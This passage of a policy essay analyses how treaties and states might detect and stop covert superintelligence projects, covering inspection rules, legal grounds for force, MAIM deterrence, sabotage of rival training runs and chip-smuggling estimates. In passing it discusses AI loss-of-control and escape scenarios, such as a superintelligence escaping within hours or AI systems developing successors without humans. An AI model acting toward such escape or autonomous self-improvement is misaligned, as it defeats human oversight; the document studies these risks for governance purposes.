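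Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic because the two countries lead the world in AI, no agreement would work without both, and a council of two can change the rules quickly. They would also have the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, so that neither has to rely on the agency's judgement. The agreement's technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. In the dispute that matters most, the agency would therefore collect the evidence and the two rivals would judge it separately.

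### How other treaties approve inspections

Both drafts borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires at least 30 of its 51 council members to vote in favour of an inspection. An earlier text required only a simple majority, but China held out for a higher number.

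| Text | What it takes to start an inspection | Time allowed for the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Fewer than 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | 12 hours |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 30 of 51 members vote for it | 96 hours |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 8 of 15 members vote for it | None stated |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | The United States and China both agree | None stated |

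The missing deadline is a strange gap, since the texts set their other time limits in hours. The draft treaty also lets the accuser and the accused vote, and the United States and China would always have seats. If one accused the other, each side would start with one vote and the other 13 states would decide. Many of those states would depend on one or both countries for trade or security. If states abstained to stay out of the quarrel, the inspection would still proceed under the chemical weapons rule, but their abstentions would help the accused under either MIRI text.

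These inspection procedures have little track record. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so its inspectors have only held exercises. The chemical weapons procedure is easy to start but has apparently never been used, and an accuser has reasons to hesitate. It would have to reveal some of its intelligence, it might provoke a retaliatory request, and if the inspectors found nothing, it would have cleared its rival. MIRI's drafts partly address this problem by letting the council propose an inspection based on the agency's own analysis, without waiting for a government to make the accusation.

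### How the nuclear inspectors reach a conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has decades of practice at judging what a state might be hiding. Its inspectors originally concentrated on the material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities, and in 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol. In states that accept it, inspectors can visit more kinds of site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

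For each of these states, the agency's staff compare the declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments, and ask the state to explain any inconsistencies. If no serious question remains, the agency concludes that all of the country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. It bases this on finding "no indication" of undeclared material or activities, but does not claim that there are none. In the early 2020s it drew this conclusion for a little over 70 of the roughly 135 states with the protocol in force. It was still evaluating the rest, and vouched only for what they had declared.

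A yearly conclusion like this would help a state that had complied convince others that it had. The draft treaty does not provide for one, although the agency's divisions would collect much of the necessary information. An AI agency would also find such a conclusion harder to reach. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can pick up on a cotton swipe years later, but a training run leaves no comparable trace in the building, so a finding of "no indication" would be weaker evidence of compliance.

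The IAEA can also report a state without proving a breach. Under its standard agreement, its 35-member Board of Governors may go to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The state therefore bears much of the burden of explanation. The board reported North Korea in 1993, after the country refused to let inspectors into two suspected waste sites. The agency had asked for access partly because of American satellite images, and Scher and colleagues cite the case to show that an international body can use national intelligence.

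In 2011 IAEA staff judged that a building in the Syrian desert, which Israel had bombed four years earlier, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's board found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. An international agency can therefore reach a finding on evidence that makes a breach very likely but does not prove it. However, the IAEA has little power to punish a country afterwards. The Security Council has that power, but its members may not agree to use it.

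The body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention has itself penalised a member state using a lower standard than criminal proof. In 2020 its investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in 2017. The member states then voted, 87 to 15, to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation, including its vote. This is probably the nearest precedent for the agency that MIRI wants, but the penalty was mild. The investigators also had casualties, munition fragments and samples to work from, whereas anyone alleging a covert AI project may first have to show that there is something to investigate.

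### What counts as "credible"

Neither draft defines "credible", the word on which it depends most. "Credible information" is enough for a challenge inspection, and "credible evidence" is enough for a state to sabotage or bomb a data centre. If the word means the same thing in both places, the drafts require no more certainty for an air strike than for an inspection, even though a mistaken air strike kills people and may start a war, while a mistaken inspection exposes some of an innocent state's secrets and causes a few days of disruption.

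The word "credible" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a source or a conclusion. Analysts might find the engineer credible, because he plainly worked at the company and knows what a server hall looks like, and still put the chance of a hidden data centre at 40 per cent. One government could call that credible evidence and another could deny it, each using an ordinary sense of the word.

The International Criminal Court shows how a treaty can avoid this. Its judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a suspect committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds to believe" it before they send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt before they convict. An AI treaty could likewise allow an inspection on reasonable suspicion, require a breach to be likely before the council took away hardware, and allow force only when a breach was nearly certain.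 In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the November report, Scher (2025) described a similar approach, in which the world would step up monitoring and inspections on "a little bit of evidence" and destroy AI infrastructure only as a last resort. The two drafts rank the measures by severity in much the same way, but they don't specify how much more evidence each step requires.

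Better wording would not help much where there is little evidence to grade, and Scher said in the same talk that small data centres and bans on research would be hard to verify.

### When the accuser is the judge

The agency has a smaller role where the stakes are highest. *Article XII* of the draft treaty, which the November text repeats with small changes, lets a single state take protective action before others agree. The state needs credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. It may then sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. The measures must be necessary and proportionate, and the state should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

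It can skip those steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Since 10,000 chips can cross the limit in three days, a government could almost always find a reason to skip the steps.

A state that acts must publish its protective purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and must promise to stop when they are met. It does not have to publish its evidence. The council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise the state if the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. An attack on a real bitcoin mine would presumably fail that test, but the draft does not explicitly provide for compensating the owner. In the November text the council judges by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against its own strike. The proposal then looks a lot like letting states act on their own intelligence, with some procedural requirements.

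Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for the council's ruling before acting. They also argue that a written threat is more effective than an unspoken one because a would-be violator knows what to expect, and that it can include limits, such as the draft's bans on annexation and regime change.

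This is a fair defence of having some clause on force, but a weaker defence of this one, which does more than describe how frightened states behave. The parties promise not to treat "measured" protective action as provocation and not to retaliate. Today, a government that doubts its evidence has to worry about what happens if it is wrong, and the promise would remove part of that worry. Requiring the council's approval before any use of force would keep that worry in place, but it would delay the attack or, in the two-member version, prevent it if the target was a member.

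An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), avoids the problem by leaving enforcement out. It sets the same limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. A government that suspects dangerous AI work must report it to the Security Council and investigate credible threats, and states settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The parties promise to negotiate later over an agency to enforce the treaty. Nobody could use the treaty to justify an air strike, but it would also do little to stop a permanent member of the Security Council that had decided to cheat, since that state could veto any measure against itself.

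### Self-defence, and states that never joined

The justification for force is probably the weakest legal claim in either draft. Both cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and add that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike first. Those who believe it may do so usually cite the British destruction in 1837 of the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General on security accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack. It said a state should take more distant dangers to the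 Security Council, giving the example of a country acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. A secret training run is closer to that example than to an imminent attack.

MIRI's supporters could answer that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to stop it arrives, as some lawyers already hold. If a finished superintelligence could escape within hours, that last chance comes during training, when the chips are still in one place. However, nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit low. That uncertainty is a good argument for a cautious limit, but it also makes it hard to claim that any particular run above the limit is about to cause a catastrophe.

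There may also be no attack to defend against, because the disaster that MIRI fears most is an accident in which developers lose control of a system they meant to use. A government running such a project may be reckless without intending to harm anyone abroad. Under international law, necessity can excuse a state that acts in the face of grave and imminent peril, and it fits an accident better than self-defence does. But few lawyers think it can excuse a major attack on another country.

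States that join the treaty can, to some extent, agree in advance to let others act on their territory. The African Union's founding act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly of leaders makes that decision, while MIRI's drafts would let any single party make it. It is also unclear whether a government that has changed its mind remains bound by its earlier consent. To prevent a sudden exit, the drafts require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters.

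A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The parties can refuse to sell chips to a state that has not joined, but they cannot give themselves a right to bomb it. Except in self-defence, they would need permission from the Security Council, which can bind every UN member. The drafts list an appeal to the Council as one of several steps to try before using force, but against a state outside the treaty, Council authorisation would generally be the only lawful route to force. Even if the United States and China agreed, Russia, France or Britain could veto the authorisation.

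MIRI expects the coalition to deal with most outsiders through incentives and export controls. Countries that join would get supervised computing power and technical help, while those that stay out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, almost all of which come from a handful of firms in countries likely to be in the coalition. If an outsider went ahead with forbidden AI development anyway, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents. These cases show that powerful states are willing to punish and sabotage a forbidden programme, but both countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what other states did to them does not establish a legal right to do the same to a country that never signed.

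Likewise, only parties to the treaty promise not to retaliate. If the coalition bombed a data centre in a country outside the treaty, that would clearly be an armed attack, and Article 51 would allow the country to defend itself.

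## The case for states acting on their own intelligence

The best-known argument for letting each state judge for itself involves no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a great power will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds, and that a government expecting sabotage will see little point in starting. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

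They argue that rivals lose whichever way the project turns out. If the state controls its superintelligence, it may soon have weapons that cancel out everyone else's nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system may threaten every country, including the builder's allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises would not help much, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful intentions.

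Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between MAIM as a forecast and MAIM as advice, and a reader can accept the forecast while rejecting the advice. The advice is to prepare cyberattacks in advance, tell rivals what would provoke them, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which MAIM's proposers wrote for general readers in TIME, said the United States must make clear that any destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

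### From spying to missile strikes

In the invented case, a government that followed this advice would not need to notify anyone about the hall in the industrial park. It would start with espionage, perhaps by hacking the phones of the engineer's former colleagues to find out what the company was training. If the findings were alarming, it would move to covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could introduce small errors so that the finished model performed badly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the company might never notice the sabotage. An overt cyberattack on the cooling system or the power supply would be harder to miss. Missile strikes on the building are near the top of the escalation ladder, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they will probably be unnecessary. Threats against targets unrelated to AI are higher still.

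No court, inspector or third state has to agree before any of these steps. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a project becomes a target when a rival sees it as an imminent threat. They set no minimum probability for that threat, and a state could lose a data centre without having broken any rule. For MAIM to enforce a norm against covert AI development, states would first have to agree on what the norm forbids. Hendrycks and Khoja hope such an agreement will follow, because the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

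They expect rivals to know where a leading AI project is and to be able to steal the details of what it is doing. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, they wrote in September 2025, and leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The hall in the invented case is much smaller. Its 10,000 chips cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and a foreign spy service might not know to look for it. If rivals threaten to sabotage any dangerous project they can see, a government also has a good reason to hide its own.

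### What the spies would have to see

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, finds MAIM's logic compelling but doubts that spies can supply the evidence it needs. He makes four objections in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

One problem is that analysts would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are poor guides to progress when a better algorithm can do the same work with less hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Counting chips can also cause a false alarm. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is advancing rapidly, when it is preparing a national cloud computing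 service.

A laboratory could also make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a foreign agency had a clear picture of what had happened. The work is also dispersed. By Arnold's count, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models in August 2025, some at several sites. He thinks Chinese spies probably have the easier job, because American laboratories have weak security and China's government can watch its own people more closely. Chinese firms do publish many of their models, which helps outsiders. Still, the two governments would be making the same decision with evidence of unequal quality, and the one with weaker evidence might well assume the worst.

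Arnold's remaining objection is that spying itself can cause escalation. Training records that show how far a project has got would also help a rival catch up, so the victim can't tell why they were stolen. Each government would tighten its secrecy in response, and might plant false reports to make its programme look less advanced. If the other government saw through them, it would wonder what else was false. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold points out that botched missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation. Wildeford adds, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a government able to sabotage a rival's model might prefer to steal it.

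Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems would trouble any race to superintelligence. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if governments rejected MAIM. But it doesn't improve the evidence, and governments must rely on that evidence more under MAIM. A government that has announced it will disrupt dangerous projects can't wait when its intelligence is poor, as it could if it had made no such commitment. It must either act on that intelligence or let its rival see that it was bluffing.

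### The fear of being attacked first

Uncertainty about each other's progress could lead two rival governments to attack even if neither wanted a war. Suppose government A believes that government B would attack if B thought A was close to superintelligence. A then has a reason to strike first. B can work this out, which gives B a reason to strike even earlier. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral".

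Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units of something it values if its rival strikes first, 40 if it strikes first itself and suffers retaliation, and nothing if neither attacks. Striking first is the better choice if the government puts the chance of a rival attack above 40 per cent. At 30 per cent it would wait. But the rival may guess that the government is nervous and move some of its forces into position as a precaution. The government notices, raises its estimate to 45 per cent and is now ready to attack, although it has learned nothing new about the rival's AI.

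Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that researchers "vary dramatically" on how likely a preventive war over AI is, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming too powerful later. Hendrycks and colleagues are at the high end and Burdette and colleagues (2025) at the low end. There is no track record to settle the disagreement, so the estimates depend on how each author expects frightened leaders to behave. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. The chance that China would attack for that reason must be lower, because it would also have to detect the project in advance and decide that an attack was worth the risk.

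Others doubt that governments think this way. Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) uses MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, says that American officials assumed they would stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a more gradual contest, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that gives one country complete dominance, but he accepts that leaders who believed otherwise might be tempted to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their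 models.

Patell and Guest would reduce rivals' fear by having the United States commit not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. They admit that this promise is hard to believe. The United States might keep it today to protect its reputation but care little about that once it had overwhelming power, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who made the promise. But rivals may also doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that it would want to use it against them, and the more they doubt this, the less reassurance they need.

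A promise of restraint is much less useful when the project is secret, because a state can't reassure anyone about how it will use a system it denies building. Promising to behave well also doesn't address fears of an accident, since a well-meaning government could still lose control of the system.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to MAIM within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. As Mazarr restates their critique, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because it is not obvious when to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might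 also be able to prevent the attack. The RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which the two countries would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity.

They also argued that even a believable threat might not deter. A government that halts its project loses the project. If it goes ahead and suffers an attack, it loses much the same thing, so it may as well try. Some algebra shows how much this matters. Let $V$ be the value a government places on getting superintelligence first, $q$ the chance that its project survives sabotage, and $c$ whatever an attack costs beyond the loss of the project. Going ahead beats stopping unless

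$$(1-q)\,c > qV, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{q}{1-q}\,V.$$

If sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, it deters a government only if the extra loss it inflicts exceeds a ninth of the value of superintelligence. A government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance is unlikely to consider the destruction of a few buildings that great a loss.

Nine in ten may also be generous. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a MIRI essay giving David Abecassis's own views and not the institute's, argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved copy. If hackers started corrupting the model on day 200 of the 290-day training run from the section on proof, and the engineers noticed on day 240, they could return to the copy from day 200 and lose 40 days. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment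 machines, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines within its reach. In war games that Abecassis had seen, which he admits are a limited sample, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly.

If sabotage only causes delay, the government making the threat has to raise $c$ instead by threatening things other than the AI project, which makes a wider war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how better security could have a similar effect. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

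The calculation holds only if leaders take any gamble with a favourable average outcome, and many do not. Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious government might give up a project that would probably end in a wasted fortune or a war, however large the prize.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply differently, arguing that MAIM can help even if the race continues. If rivals threaten mainly the most dangerous methods, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. Money spent on protecting a project also can't be spent on research. They add that a state that hardened its project against attack and refused to negotiate would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

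That last inference is weak. A state that expects sabotage will protect its data centres whether or not it is planning anything forbidden, just as an innocent state may have good reasons to turn inspectors away. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and defend parts of its own AI infrastructure, so that no rival thinks a first strike would succeed. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when each superpower kept weapons that could survive an attack and so gave the other little reason to start one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient to deter conflict. But MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, so a government that had adopted it could see these protections as preparation for a bid for dominance.

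### What would trigger an attack

A threat can deter a government only if that government knows roughly what would trigger the threat. Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human involvement. Abecassis objects that AI is taking over research gradually, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Once the research was fully automated, the government's rivals might have only days or weeks to find out and respond.

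Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also think that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws that use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" also constrain behaviour.

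Neither comparison fits covert AI development well. Everyone notices when a country's power grid goes down, but few people outside a laboratory would know that its AI systems had stopped needing human researchers. Courts eventually settle disputes about what is "reasonable", whereas under MAIM the accused state might learn what the threat had meant only when its data centre stopped working. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that in the worst case an early, limited attack would have to serve as the signal that a line had been crossed, which works if the victim notices the attack and correctly guesses the reason for it.

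Inspections would make the line easier to police. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily, and an attack on them would be more likely to succeed. Drawing the line there would, however, delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He later helped write MIRI's November 2025 agreement, which adopts limits of this kind.

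*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more optimistic that rivals could make the threat of sabotage stable. It says that such threats may become the default, and that they would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and had enough ability to sabotage them. It adds that states could increase both their visibility and their ability to sabotage. But if they did so by spying more, the spying could itself cause escalation, as Arnold objects.

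### Who judges, and who reviews the judgement

MAIM and MIRI's draft treaty both allow a state to use force before anyone has proved a breach. But the treaty sets the training limit in advance and requires an attacker to publish its targets and face a review by the council. Under MAIM, the state that suspects a rival decides what counts as a threat, weighs its own evidence and carries out the attack, and no one is responsible for checking whether it was right. The difference is smaller if the United States and China are the only council members.

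RAND's researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the rival's attempt to gain total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Even setting aside the legal limits in Article 51, this reply works only if the project exists and the attacker has understood it correctly. Both points are in dispute in a case of suspected covert AI development. If the hall in the invented case really contains a bitcoin mine, destroying it is an unprovoked attack.

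Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can work even if the victim never finds out who sabotaged its project. This may help prevent a war, since it is hard to retaliate against an unknown attacker. But suppose a government's hackers secretly ruin a weather model they mistook for a forbidden one. The company may blame a software bug, while the government records a success and trusts the same source next time. The draft treaty's council would at least have a published target to investigate.

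## How much evidence a covert AI project would leave

All three views depend on how much outsiders could find out about a project that its owners want to hide. If a covert project nearly always left proof, insisting on proof would do little harm. If it left almost no trace, neither an international agency nor a foreign spy service would have much to act on. How much evidence a project leaves depends mostly on its size. Half a million chips in one place would be very hard to miss, a site with 10,000 could pass for a factory, and a dozen researchers with a few machines would leave hardly any physical evidence.

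### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks: determining what a state's declared chips are doing and confirming that it has no others. The study, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It describes six "layers" of verification that are independent enough that a state that evades one must still evade the rest.

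Three of the layers use equipment. Security features inside the chips would log traces of each chip's activity, and inspectors could compare the logs with the work the operator declared. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips for the same comparison. Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors can estimate how much computing a hall did from the power it consumed, then check whether the declared jobs account for it. They would also rerun some of those jobs on a computer that both sides trust, to check that the operator described them truthfully.

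Records of a data centre's computing would have to balance very closely to expose a small forbidden training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the top speed of 16 H100s at 15,840 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second, or 990 for each chip. If a declared hall of 10,000 H100s averages 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about $1.25 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year. A forbidden run at the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ would use 0.8 per cent of that, or just under three days' work. An honest operator could easily lose three days a year to crashes and repairs, so a gap of that size is poor evidence of a forbidden run. A run of $10^{26}$ would take up most of the year, which is far too long for an operator to explain as maintenance.

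The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence, which includes spies, hacking and intercepted messages. All three can produce evidence about hidden sites as well as declared ones.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and they outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they identify. But they expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make much more progress. For a site that a state denies having, other governments would have to rely on insiders, intelligence work and tracing the chips. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

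### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips rather than count on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and several can increasingly work together as one. Chips come from very few places, and as the UN's brief points out, they are physical objects, so they can't be copied the way data and algorithms can.

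NVIDIA designs most AI chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three firms dominate the special memory that the chips need. Under a treaty, inspectors in the factories could count components at each stage of production, including discarded defective ones. They would then know how many new chips exist and where each one went first. China has a growing chip industry, so the method would work there only if China let inspectors into its factories too.

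Chips sold before the treaty are a harder problem, because a sales record identifies the buyer but not where the chip is today. A real case resembles the missing chips in the invented one. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA's catalogue of the equipment at its sites listed only about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips have been smuggled into China, includes the missing 50,000 among the suspected cases but allows that none of them may have reached China. The gap would look the same if Megaspeed had stored the chips or resold them lawfully.

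Customs records can reveal shipments that no company has admitted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. But two countries' trade figures often differ for more ordinary reasons, such as their customs services classifying the same goods differently or disagreeing about where a shipment started. Even a clear record of servers crossing a border doesn't show who has them now.

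### What smuggling has already shown

American export controls have tested how well outsiders can track chips that someone wants to hide. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In one reported case, a smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

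Using another year of cases, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips and roughly a third of China's.

The cases that prosecutors and journalists have publicly alleged add up to much less than that, just under 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this total. One is Megaspeed, and the other is an American indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips through a front company. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

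To estimate total smuggling from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share is detected. It used a range of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the known cases would cover 300,000 chips, and the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent or 3 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between the two rates.

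People with good access to the facts have also disagreed about whether chip smuggling happens. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted NVIDIA chips in about three dozen desert data centres. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, contradicted him. The reported plans did not settle the disagreement, because a firm can plan to install chips it does not have.

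A state hiding chips from a treaty would be harder to catch than these smugglers in some respects and easier in others. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of export-controlled chips, so dealers advertise them, and a Wall Street Journal reporter spoke to 25 of more than 70 distributors. A government running a secret project would be very unlikely to allow that. But China has no duty to help the United States enforce American export rules, whereas under a treaty it would have to open its records and explain discrepancies. The chips already smuggled would make a register harder to compile, since the manufacturers' sales records often place them in the wrong country.

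### How many chips could stay hidden

Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, guesses that its inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, though he says nobody knows. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to locate all their AI chips and move them into data centres that each can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario.

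Astral Codex Ten treats the other 1.5 per cent as a share of all existing chips in one place and of China's chips in another. The difference is large, because China has only around a tenth of the world's stock. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The figure of 98.5 per cent therefore describes roughly the worst case in that range.

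The estimates also refer to different dates, so the table converts each one into a share of the world stock at the relevant date. The scenario assumes a stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Epoch AI's *Changelog* implies a stock of about 20 million in April 2026, since a correction of 1 million changed the total by around 5 per cent.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | World stock | Share of stock |
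|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's guess at what a treaty would miss | 10,000–500,000 | 20 million | 0.05–2.5% |
| AI Futures Project, Chinese diversion (80% interval) | 200,000–2.8 million | 200 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| AI Futures Project, covert project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 200 million | 0.25% |
| Epoch AI, smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (90% interval) | 290,000–1.6 million | 20 million | 1.5–8% |

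Applied to the 2026 stock, the AI Futures Project's range would come to between 20,000 and 280,000 chips, which falls inside Scher's. The two guesses therefore agree better than they seem to, though Scher is counting every chip that inspectors miss anywhere and the AI Futures Project is counting one Chinese effort. (Its median for that effort was about 1.5 million chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds them later. The branch with 500,000 is on the low side.)

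Nobody has tested either guess, and both come from people who want an agreement. Smugglers have already moved a larger share of the world's chips than either group expects a determined government to hide. Both guesses also assume that inspectors will get much better records than exist today.

Public information can't yet support a count that precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the computing power available to China. Adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented cloud capacity gave 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Adding up the work that Chinese companies need done gave 2.8 million, though that estimate's author admits to a good deal of guesswork. The two figures are very close for this kind of exercise, but the difference between them is ten times the number of chips missing in the invented case.

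The hidden stock should shrink over time as chips fail, but Scher knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. The danger it poses also depends on what everyone else is doing. In Plan A, authorised projects keep growing, and about half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research and development. A covert project with 500,000 chips would have one for every 200 used in that authorised work, and Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Under MIRI's agreement, everyone else has stopped, so the same 500,000 chips would be far more dangerous.

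### What a hidden data centre looks like from outside

The size of the hidden stock determines how fast it can train a model and how much power it draws. At 990 teraFLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, 500,000 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in

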